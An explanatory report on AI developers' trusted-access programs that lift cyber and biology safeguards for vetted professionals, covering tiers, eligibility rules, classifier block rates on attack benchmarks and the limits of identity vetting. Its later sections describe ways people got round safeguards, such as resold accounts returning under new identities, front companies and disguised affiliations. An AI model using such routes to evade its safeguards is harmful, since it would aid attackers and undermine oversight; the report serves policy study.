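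The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* said that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber appeared three days after OpenAI delayed Astra, and that the Preparedness Framework governs how capable a model is, not who may use it. The second claim is slightly too strong, because OpenAI counts vetting as a safeguard under the framework. But a High or Critical rating doesn't determine what an applicant must prove, which OpenAI decides separately when it sets the program's rules.

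### Project Glasswing and the first verification program

Anthropic's approach began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't want to sell to the public. In April 2026 the company announced that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work.

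Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, including some who might not deploy them safely. Defenders could use the time until then to find and repair flaws, and the early discoveries suggested there were many. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

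In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, it believed, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. The same month, it released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public with classifiers that blocked dual-use cyber work.

A separate Cyber Verification Program served security professionals who used Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. It was free, had a single level and lifted only the blocks on high-risk dual-use work. Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days, acknowledged that it would sometimes reject eligible applicants by mistake, and offered an appeal form. A penetration tester could get these blocks lifted on Opus within days but had no comparable way to get access to Mythos, which Anthropic was giving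 to the organisations it considered most important.

In August, Anthropic connected Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans a business customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. This gave customers some of the model's abilities without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. A customer who receives only a patch can't ask for an exploit. The argument is weaker for descriptions of flaws, since a detailed description of an unrepaired flaw would still help an attacker. Part of the protection therefore depends on whether customers own the code they scan.

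### The three tiers since October 2026

Anthropic merged Glasswing and the verification program in October. Every tier of the new Cyber Verification Program includes Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and the tiers differ in which classifier blocks Anthropic lifts. The table below summarises the rules Anthropic has published.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
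| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, and finding out which vulnerabilities are real and urgent | Authorised penetration testing, imitation of real attackers, development of exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Applicants | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters, individual researchers | In-house and government red teams, penetration-testing firms | Organisations that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
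| Evidence | Identity or business verification, description of the work | The same, plus proof of professional testing | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Security attestations | Multi-factor sign-in, short-lived API keys | Phishing-resistant sign-in, short-lived keys, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The same as Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
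| Target decision time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. They need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported that existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already use. New applicants for that tier face an in-depth review that involves the US government.

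The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A company applying for its own red team must show that it has a serious security program, for example with a current certificate for ISO 27001 (an international standard for managing information security) or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The company must also name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. It also needs one sign of competence, such as a recognised certification, published research or a redacted test report. Government teams provide the same material, except for proof of a wider security program.

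In every tier, Anthropic prohibits election interference, mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion and any request with stated malicious intent. The ban on physical damage matters most in Specialized Access, where a team testing a power grid may look for a way to cut the supply but may not actually cut it.

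Anthropic tested the tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt each of the ten multistage cyber operations in the CyScenarioBench benchmark five times. Without membership, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. Its success rate without any safeguards is 67.6%, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

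On these exercises, the cyber classifiers provide no protection against someone with Red Team Access. The additional blocks in that tier must concern work outside the benchmark, such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. The count of 46 may overstate the protection under Defense Access, because a block "at some point" may come after the model has completed several steps of an attack. Four attempts also succeeded completely. If someone misused a Defense account, the classifiers would make an attack much harder but still possible.

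Anthropic may still reject an organisation that meets the listed criteria. In October, it gave several possible grounds for doing so, including doubts about the organisation's identity, a main business outside cyber defence, and a risk that someone could divert the capabilities or force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. A private contractor that works mostly for an intelligence agency may therefore have more difficulty qualifying than a government red team, which has its own category.

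### A small testing firm applies for Red Team Access

Suppose a firm with five employees has tested clients' networks for three years. Two of its testers hold the OSCP, a practical certification in offensive security. The firm has no accreditation and has never received public credit for finding a vulnerability.

Red Team Access is open only to organisations that use Claude Enterprise or Claude Console, Anthropic's platform for developers, so a firm on the cheaper Team plan would have to switch. An administrator then applies through Anthropic's Verification Portal, preferably from an email address at the firm's own domain. The administrator must choose business verification, because an individual application can lead only to Defense Access.

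Next, the firm attests to its security controls, which may be the hardest part of the application for five people. A large company already has managed laptops, background checks and limits on which outside systems its computers can contact, but a small firm may have to introduce them all to apply.

The firm then has to prove that it does professional testing. The usual route for a testing company requires just one of four things in the firm's own name:

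- authority to assign numbers in the CVE system, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams
- a recent credit for a vulnerability in the CVE catalogue
- an accreditation such as CREST or CHECK

Because it has none of these, the firm must use the alternative for smaller companies, which requires all of the following: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. The firm qualifies, but it has only two certified testers and would no longer meet the requirement if one left. A single recent CVE credit would replace the whole list, so a very small firm might do better to find and report a vulnerability than to hire another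 certified tester.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently. The firm should link to its testers' entries in the certification body's directory, since a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The firm can use its own website to describe its services. The names on the documents must match the firm's name, and the administrator should check everything before submitting, because they can't edit or cancel the application afterwards.

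If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it receives that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest. It can then analyse malware or validate vulnerabilities in its own systems, but it can't yet use the exemption to develop exploits. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, but reviews currently take longer.

If Anthropic approves the application, the firm's administrator assigns the exemption to the testers named in it. The approval covers only work on the firm's own systems, so the firm needs a second approval before it can use the exemption for paying clients. If Anthropic refuses, the firm keeps Defense Access and can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence.

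OpenAI gives applicants less information than Anthropic does about what they need to qualify. It bases its decisions on identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. Its help article doesn't specify which certificate or how much experience would be enough for Daybreak Red. Anthropic's list of requirements is demanding, but a firm can use it to find out what it lacks before applying.

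### Broad access or a head start for a few

OpenAI expanded its program a week after the launch of Glasswing and presented the expansion as a matter of fairness. The company thought it neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and wanted objective criteria that it could increasingly apply automatically. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. By Axios' count, only about 40 organisations were getting access to Mythos Preview at the time.

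Both companies expected attackers to obtain similar tools, but they disagreed about which defenders needed help first. Anthropic chose organisations whose repairs protect many others. A flaw fixed in Linux, for example, is fixed for everyone who installs the update. OpenAI's argument for broader access is stronger for weaknesses that exist in only one place, such as a hospital's badly configured server. No update from a large software company will repair that, so the hospital's own security team, or a small firm it hires, needs the tools. But broader access exempts more users, which increases the risk.

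The contrast in April partly reflected a difference between the models. OpenAI was widening access to GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a variant of a model already on sale, while Anthropic was holding back a new model it considered much more dangerous. Once OpenAI had a model it rated Critical, it also started with a small group whose members it wouldn't name. Anthropic has meanwhile widened access, and a bug bounty hunter with a paid consumer subscription can now apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos models. The equivalent Daybreak Blue member gets no exemption on Astra. The exemptions differ in strength, though, and Defense Access still blocked most of the attack exercises.

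Each approach gives the developer influence over a market in which it isn't neutral. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that access to models had become a competitive advantage for security companies, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. A testing firm with Red Team Access can offer work that a rival still waiting for a decision can't. Published criteria only reduce this problem, because both companies keep discretion over whom they admit.

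Google is a launch partner in Anthropic's Glasswing program and a cloud provider through which approved customers can use Claude. Neither role shows whether Google exempts vetted defenders from safeguards on its own Gemini models. Axios used OpenAI and Anthropic as its examples of selective access, but other developers may also have such programs.

### Vulnerabilities found, patches released and misuse

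The largest published result comes from Glasswing. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the total are rated high or critical severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

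The partners' total comes from only 33 reports, which average about 3,900 vulnerabilities each, and the organisations classified their findings differently. Glasswing had admitted roughly 200 organisations by June, so a total five times as large would be plausible if the others had found about as many each. But partners with a lot to report may have been more likely to respond. Axios also noted in April that some security experts doubt that many of the flaws AI tools find are new or easy to exploit.

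Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches released so far, about seven for every 100 vulnerabilities. The ratio is rough, because one patch can fix several flaws and some partners may not report their repairs. Even so, it weakens the case for giving defenders a head start, because a defender who has found a flaw but not repaired it is still exposed to an attacker who finds it independently.

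OpenAI's results are harder to attribute to its trusted-access program. By April, its code-scanning product Codex Security had helped fix more than 3,000 high and critical vulnerabilities, but that product is separate from the exemptions. OpenAI's own researchers used GPT‑5.6‑Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and over 400 in an operating system kernel. These findings show what the model can do, but not what outside members have done with it. The security company SpecterOps, an early customer, told OpenAI that the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved in weeks. OpenAI chose to publish that testimonial, so it may not be typical.

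Independent data suggest that discoveries did increase. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the number of high- and critical-severity entries in the CVE catalogue in June was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement. The timing fits the launch of these programs, but the catalogue includes flaws that people found with public models or without AI, so it can't show how many discoveries required an exemption. Since any user can have Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, some of Glasswing's discoveries would probably be possible today with the standard safeguards on.

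There is much less evidence about misuse. OpenAI tells applicants in *Request Daybreak Access* that its identity and use-case checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work together with its other safeguards. Its program announcements from February to August don't include the number of members it caught misusing their access or removed. Without those figures, outsiders can't estimate how often an exemption helped an attacker, though they can count the flaws that defenders found.

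## Programs for biological and chemical research

The biology programs mainly admit institutions, whereas a bug bounty hunter who works alone can apply for relaxed cyber safeguards with a photo ID and a description of the work. Anyone who fills in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* must name an organisation and have the authority to apply on its behalf. Anthropic says its program is for life-science professionals, but it makes its strongest biology model available only to what it calls "vetted organizations".

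The possible harm explains much of the difference. A hacker usually damages the organisation he attacks, or others that run the same software, whereas a pathogen that spreads from person to person can kill people with no connection to the original target. Anthropic blocked almost all biology in Fable 5 because its tests indicated that the model could give a malicious user help he couldn't find elsewhere. The company also cited a 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programs. People with the skills to work in such programs know how to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

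Biological threats are also much harder to fix than software flaws. Glasswing's partners have been slow to fix the flaws they found, but a software company that knows about a flaw can usually write a patch and send it to every customer. The nearest equivalent for a pathogen is a vaccine or a drug, which someone has to develop, test on people and manufacture. When the World Health Organization declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda a public health emergency in May 2026, there was no licensed vaccine against that strain (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*).

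Institutions already supervise most legitimate work with dangerous pathogens. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that pharmaceutical companies handle dangerous material all the time under their own rules, so "we can piggyback on those protocols", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Relying on these protocols is a sensible way to find people who know how to work safely, but laboratories wrote them for materials and experiments. A biosafety officer who approves an experiment wouldn't normally see what the scientist asks an AI model. Much of modern biology is also done on computers. Someone who designs proteins or analyses genomes may have no laboratory, and therefore no protocols for the developer to rely on.

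### OpenAI's routes for biologists

OpenAI offers institutions several kinds of access, which differ in the models they cover.

| Route | Who it is for | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Select institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services, with more detailed answers on dual-use subjects |
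| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations, including new customers | Use of the general-purpose models for approved biology work |
| GPT‑Rosalind | Organisations doing frontier life-science research, through a separate request | OpenAI's most capable models for biology |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Vetted developers of defensive tools, and selected US government and allied partners | GPT‑Rosalind, with OpenAI sponsoring the developers' access |

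The Special Access Program seems to be the oldest. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* links it to the safety report for ChatGPT Agent, a July 2025 model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in biology. An institution applies through its account representative, and OpenAI reviews the institution's governance, biosafety and security controls, and intended work. OpenAI doesn't give a minimum standard for any of these, so an institution can't tell in advance whether it qualifies.

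Trusted Access for Biology Research is easier to apply for because it has a public form, and an institution that has never used OpenAI's services can fill it in and accept the standard customer agreement. OpenAI checks the organisation's identity, the applicant's connection to it and the proposed use, and may ask for more documents before or after approval. OpenAI doesn't specify on the form which classifiers it relaxes or how much the models' own refusals change. These details matter because, in OpenAI's cyber program, removing the classifiers alone made almost no difference to the most sensitive requests.

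Applicants who need more biological capability must request GPT‑Rosalind separately. This resembles the step from Daybreak Blue to Daybreak Red, but GPT‑Rosalind doesn't necessarily refuse less than other models. Restricting a powerful model to vetted users is itself a safeguard, and OpenAI could do this while still blocking the same subjects.

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026 to give defenders an advantage. For outside developers, it covers tools for modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks early, screening, and non-pharmaceutical interventions (measures other than drugs and vaccines). Government partners can use GPT‑Rosalind for early-warning systems, outbreak planning, diagnostics and medical countermeasures (drugs, vaccines and other products that protect people against biological threats).

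Buntz reports what some early partners planned to do with the model:

- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is combining it with supercomputer simulations to design and evaluate countermeasures.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to build it into a system that screens mutant enzymes, partly for use in treatments and partly to characterise biological threats.
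- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations is using it to speed up vaccine development, including for the Ebola outbreak.

These are plans rather than results, and they come from institutions that would pass almost any legitimacy check. Defence and attack also overlap most in this kind of work, since nobody can characterise a biological threat without studying what makes it dangerous.

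### What an institution promises in the biology addendum

Customers of Trusted Access for Biology Research sign an addendum to their contract, and it is the most detailed set of terms in any of these programs. It allows only research that is legitimate, beneficial, authorised by the institution and described in the approved application. The approved uses may include:

- biomedical research, and clinical or public-health work
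- development of therapies, vaccines, diagnostics and medical countermeasures
- genomics, bioinformatics, computational biology and the analysis of biological data
- support for laboratory research
- biosafety, biosecurity and responsible-research activities
- regulatory, quality-assurance and compliance work
- scientific education under institutional supervision
- life-sciences diligence, which would normally mean checking a biotech company's science before investing in it or buying it.

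The list is broad, but each customer may do only what its own application describes. Customers must report material changes to the information they gave OpenAI, so a laboratory approved for work on diagnostics can't switch to vaccines without telling the company.

Investment firms, the last item on the list, are a poor fit for an approach that relies on laboratory protocols. An investment firm can have a good reason to ask how a biotech company's product works, but it has no biosafety officer and probably nobody trained to recognise a dangerous answer. If OpenAI approves such a firm, it has to rely on the firm's office controls instead.

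An applicant also needs a research purpose "consistent with the applicant’s institutional mission". This should exclude a marketing agency that wants help with virology. The test is much weaker for large general institutions such as universities, which also have the most people who might use the access. A university's mission is usually research and teaching in general, which would cover nearly any biology project. A small institute that specialises in malaria would find it harder to justify work on influenza.

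OpenAI also asks customers to attest to controls over their own people, because a respectable institution can employ a dishonest scientist. An institution must have misconduct policies and ways to report concerns, such as anonymous reporting or whistleblower protection. It must also have basic controls against insider risk. OpenAI's examples are periodic access reviews, separation of duties in privileged roles (so that no one person controls a sensitive process), and background checks where appropriate. The institution must name someone responsible for monitoring insider threats and overseeing use of the program. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend their access.

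A pharmaceutical company will usually meet all of these requirements. A university probably has the misconduct policy and the reporting channel, but the head of a research group may never have dealt with anyone who handles insider threats. A start-up with four scientists can hardly separate duties. The requirements favour large organisations for reasons unrelated to the quality of their science, much as the security attestations in Anthropic's cyber program favour large testing firms.

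An attestation is the customer's own statement, so its value depends partly on what happens if it is false. OpenAI treats false or outdated information as a material breach of the contract. The customer must also cover third-party claims against OpenAI that arise when the customer's access credentials are used in violation of the terms, unless the customer is a government body that can't legally agree to this. This obligation gives an institution's lawyers a reason to take supervision seriously, but it would provide little compensation after a serious biological incident, because the costs could exceed what a university or small company could pay.

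OpenAI still blocks answers "associated with weaponization or other acute risks" for approved users of its Special Access Program, and it applies its usage policies and monitors for abuse. The addendum for Trusted Access for Biology Research limits use mainly by specifying permitted purposes. OpenAI doesn't explain in either place what counts as an acute risk, so scientists and their supervisors can't be sure whether the hardest requests will be allowed.

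### How the purpose rule treats two applicants

A university group that develops vaccines might study immune escape, in which a virus changes so that protection from vaccination or earlier infection no longer works well. The group would want to know which changes to expect so that it could update its vaccine in time. It would easily pass the purpose test, because vaccine development is an approved use and this kind of research is part of a university's purpose.

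A ranking of the changes most likely to defeat the current vaccine would help the group prepare, but it would also help an attacker choose among them. Suppose the group asks the model to analyse variants that are already circulating, and then to design one that evades immunity better than any known variant. The second request could produce knowledge of a threat that doesn't yet exist, but both serve the same project and mission, so the purpose test doesn't distinguish between them.

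The requirement that the institution authorise the work is more useful here. A university committee might approve the analysis of circulating variants but refuse the design of new ones. A request for help designing variants would then fall outside the terms, even though the purpose hadn't changed. This only works if the committee considered what the group would ask an AI model to do, and if someone checks the requests afterwards. Otherwise, whether the model helps depends on whatever classifiers and refusal training OpenAI has left in place.

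The other applicant is a company that makes DNA to order. It screens orders to avoid supplying part of a dangerous pathogen, and it wants a model to help with ambiguous cases. The company should qualify, although its business is manufacturing and daily screening arguably isn't the research that the eligibility rule requires. OpenAI lists both biosecurity and compliance among the approved uses, and screening orders is part of running such a business responsibly. If the company were building a new screening tool, it could also try Rosalind Biodefense.

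Once it is approved, the company, like a penetration tester, needs information that would also help an attacker. To find out what its screening misses, it has to know how a buyer might disguise a dangerous order, and the most useful answer would be a list of the screening's weaknesses. The company also has less control than the vaccine group over what it submits, because its customers write the orders. A classifier that reads the whole prompt could flag a suspicious sequence and stop the model from examining the order that most needs attention. The company therefore needs an exemption that covers hazardous material in customers' orders as well as its own questions.

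OpenAI would be right to admit both applicants, and the purpose rule would help it do so. But the rule only establishes who has a good reason to ask about a subject, and people with very good reasons ask some of the most dangerous questions.

### From manual exemptions to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic's manually vetted exemptions of May 2025 went only to customers it already knew, so a laboratory new to the company couldn't get one.

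Fable 5 affected far more biologists when it came out in June 2026. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the affected subjects and advises against using either model for professional biology or drug development. Blocked biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5, although The Irish Times names the older Opus 4.8 as the replacement. According to the help page, Opus 4.8 receives the blocked cyber requests.

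Passing a request to a weaker model is better for the user than refusing it, and the weaker model may be good enough for much routine work. However, Opus has its own classifiers, which can also block the request. As late as October, the help page directed security professionals in this position to the Cyber Verification Program. It listed no equivalent program for biologists, only a feedback form and a promise of more details.

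Anthropic's August rewrite of the biology classifier mainly helped people outside research. Anthropic expected far fewer interruptions for users interpreting lab results, trying to understand symptoms or studying biology, and more help for healthcare professionals with clinical tasks. The company deliberately kept blocking dual-use professional research. A virologist could therefore have noticed little improvement, even though switches to a weaker model fell sharply overall.

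Later that month, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. To qualify, the head of a research group at an academic or nonprofit institution has to verify their position, and can then add other members of the laboratory. This verification doesn't lift any safeguards, so biologists and chemists on the plan were still limited to Opus-class models. By then, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a separate access program, which it was setting up with the US government so that life-science professionals could use Mythos-class models.

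At the launch of Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic expected to begin enrolling scientists in its Life Sciences Verification Program soon. By mid-November, it was inviting life-science researchers to apply to the program for Claude Mythos 5.2, and the program also covers Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic says members get refined safeguards that allow more biology, which suggests an adjusted classifier that still blocks some of it. That would be stricter than the 2025 exemptions if those switched the classifiers off altogether.

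Anthropic stores prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can monitor them. A drug developer may not want its unpublished compounds in another company's records. Anthropic is developing a system that would monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, eligible members of the cyber program who already have zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists.

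Access also depends on the US government. Its exact role in choosing participants is unclear, but it has already affected who can use these models. In 2026, Anthropic had to make Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and restored it for a set of US organisations after the government approved. A laboratory abroad may therefore have to consider export controls even if Anthropic is satisfied with its biosafety and purpose.

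### Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

Google DeepMind also has a trusted-access program that vets users for access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times. The newspaper doesn't give the program's criteria or specify whether approved biologists get relaxed safeguards or just early access to a model. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at the company investigates suspicious activity on its models, told the newspaper that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine, a difficulty the other developers also describe.

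A British project shows how the three companies' commitments differ. In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit organisation that will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The government is providing £100 million. The St Kitts Nevis Observer, which carried the announcement, lists what the companies promised:

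| Company | Commitment on access | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trusted access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense | £100 million in compute and model credits |
| Anthropic | Trusted model access | Model credits and dedicated technical support, worth up to £100 million in total with the access |
| Google DeepMind | "Will look to provide" trusted access to frontier Gemini and specialised science models | Research collaborations |

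OpenAI is the only one of the three companies to name the program it will use. Google DeepMind has promised to try to provide access. The government did not explain which safeguards any of the three will lift for the lab's scientists, or whether access will extend to the lab's partners, which include the UK Health Security Agency and the government's defence laboratory, Dstl. The lab exists to support other organisations, so an exemption limited to its own employees would be much less useful than one its partners could share.

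The lab would easily pass a purpose test, because its mission is biosecurity and almost any question about a dangerous pathogen would be consistent with that. For such a lab, developers will have to rely on supervision inside the lab and on their own limits on particular subjects. The lab is to have a scientific advisory committee, but the government had not yet announced its details.

### Chemistry

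Much less has been published about exemptions for chemists. The programs described here are all for biology or the life sciences, and chemists can use them only for work that contributes to those fields, such as drug development. A chemist who designs detectors for nerve agents might try to qualify under biosecurity or public health, but one who works on pesticides or industrial solvents would have more trouble finding a suitable category.

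Anthropic says its classifiers pass blocked "biology, chemistry, and life sciences requests" to Opus 5, but it describes the safeguards in its verification program as more permissive for biology-related work. Medicinal chemists will probably qualify, since Anthropic lists drug design and toxicology under biology. It is less clear what other chemists can do if their requests are blocked.

Safeguards can block a lot of useful research. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported results in protein design and analytical chemistry from a combination of Mythos and Opus models, and described the tasks as representative of parts of early drug development. At the time, scientists outside Anthropic couldn't use its most capable public model for life-science research.

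Chemistry has the clearest precedent for misuse. Several people who work on biological risk reminded The Irish Times of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. A similar group could apply for access through a company it controlled, so limiting access to organisations would not exclude it.

*Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that two experts in defence against chemical weapons judged the model a useful force multiplier that couldn't produce novel insights. Anthropic kept classifiers that monitor and block high-priority chemical-weapons content. The panel was very small, and its judgement is less reassuring in chemistry than it might be elsewhere, because an attacker can make a known agent such as sarin without a novel insight. He needs help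 with practical problems, which a force multiplier provides. These are good grounds for keeping some chemistry blocked for approved users too, but they don't explain why the route for legitimate chemists should be harder to find.

### Scientists' complaints and experts' caution

Fable 5 drew immediate criticism from AI researchers when they learned that it would send questions about biological and chemical research to an earlier model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The criticism was worse because Anthropic was promoting the same model's abilities in drug discovery at the time. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology, and OpenAI also concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial projects. Both developers therefore accept the main complaint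 but defend the blocks as worth the burden on researchers.

How much the safeguards hinder legitimate research depends on the work. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark covering a broad set of scientific computing tasks. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with the public safeguards, scored 74.6%, less than one percentage point lower. The effect can be much larger for a specialist, because a classifier that allows most scientific work may still block the one subject a laboratory studies.

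These scientists may not need the most powerful model if safeguards are relaxed on a weaker one. In a test of designing binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, and the earlier Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. If other work shows the same pattern, an exemption on Opus would give many protein designers most of the capability they want, and Anthropic could reserve Mythos for the few who need more. However, one company-run benchmark is weak evidence for such a policy. Opus without safeguards may also be nearly as useful as Mythos to someone who intends to misuse it, so Anthropic would still need to vet users carefully.

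Biosecurity experts doubt that anyone can measure the risk well enough to be confident about relaxing safeguards. Jasper Götting, head of AI research at SecureBio, which tests models for developers, told The Irish Times that a jump in cyber capabilities is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology typically takes slow and expensive laboratory experiments. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the research organisation RAND, said that a study to show that AI can help someone build a novel influenza virus would itself be dangerous, so researchers often can't or shouldn't run it. Developers can test cyber capabilities by giving a model a simulated network and counting how many attacks succeed, as Anthropic did for each tier of its program, but no one can safely run an equivalent test for a complete biological attack.

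This is a strong argument for moving slowly, although it doesn't establish that the risk is high. Indirect tests, such as virology exams or trials with harmless organisms, can show that a model knows more or explains better, but not whether a person could finish a weapon with its help. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that scientists had not reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology, but he considered scientists and policymakers unprepared for the threats.

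Evidence from actual misuse doesn't settle the matter either. In September Anthropic said it had found cases in which people could have used its systems towards developing biological weapons, and the claim met some scepticism, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. University of Cambridge researchers found that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, in some cases to help design explosive devices. This is evidence that violent groups are interested in AI, but the militants used widely available products and the weapons were conventional, so it provides little evidence about vetted laboratories or pathogens. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety expects a major shock in AI and biology within a year, possibly a real bioweapon incident. His prediction covers quite different events, the least severe of which would be an advance in capability rather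 than an attack.

Relman's other argument applies even if the risk is small. He warned that a single "screw-up" would destroy any remaining public trust in science and medicine, and that recovery would take years. If the mistake happened at an institution with an exemption, other laboratories would probably lose access too, including those that had followed every rule. Scientists who complain that safeguards block their work therefore have their own reasons to want strict conditions for colleagues who receive exemptions.

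## What vetting can and cannot establish

A developer can try to find out four things about an applicant: who they are, which organisation they work for, whether they can do the work they describe, and what they intend to do with the answers. Intent matters most, because a hired tester and an intruder can make the same request, but it is also the hardest to judge from an application.

### Identity and affiliation

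OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, an identity-verification company, to check documents. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification*, an individual must have the physical document with them. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also runs a know-your-customer check, like the ones banks carry out, and looks at signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

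These checks are good evidence that the account belongs to a real person. They deter people who need to stay anonymous, and they give the developer a name to ban or report. They work less well against someone who uses a stolen document or pays another person to enrol. A physical security key also would not show that the approved person had lent it to somebody else.

A ban works only if the developer can recognise the same person when they return. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes an operator who resold access to Claude, lost the accounts and came back with new identities. Anthropic asks only some users for documents, so the case shows how easily people replace an ordinary account. Replacing a verified account should be harder, but nobody has published a test of by how much.

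Developers check affiliation using business registers, registration numbers, company email addresses and matching names across documents. A register entry shows that an organisation exists, and an email address shows that the applicant controls a mailbox there, but neither shows what the organisation really does. Anthropic requires small testing firms to have been registered for at least a year, which delays an attacker who sets up a front company but does not stop one who is willing to wait.

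An affiliation can also be accurate but incomplete. In another part of the case Singh describes, a user wanted help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. A reviewer who confirmed only that the researchers existed and had scientific jobs would have missed the connection.

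### Why competence is an awkward test

In cybersecurity, competence is easier to verify than the other three. Anthropic accepts practical certifications, credits for published vulnerabilities and redacted test reports. An outsider can look up most of these, and they are hard to fake because the applicant must have done the work. In biology, the programs ask mainly about the institution and its controls, and assume it has hired competent people.

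Checking competence excludes beginners with an undergraduate's knowledge, the main concern in Anthropic's 2025 threat model. But a malicious applicant is more dangerous if he is skilled, because he can carry out the steps a model can't do for him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a beginner's chance of completing a weapon from zero to 0.1% and a specialist's from 5% to 10%. The specialist learned less from the model, but his chance of success rose 50 times as much.

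But if the specialist could have finished the weapon without the model, an exemption gives him nothing he needed. Which case is more likely depends on whether the model replaces skill or adds to it. In cybersecurity it probably does both, since an expert who can already break into one network can use a model to attack many at once.

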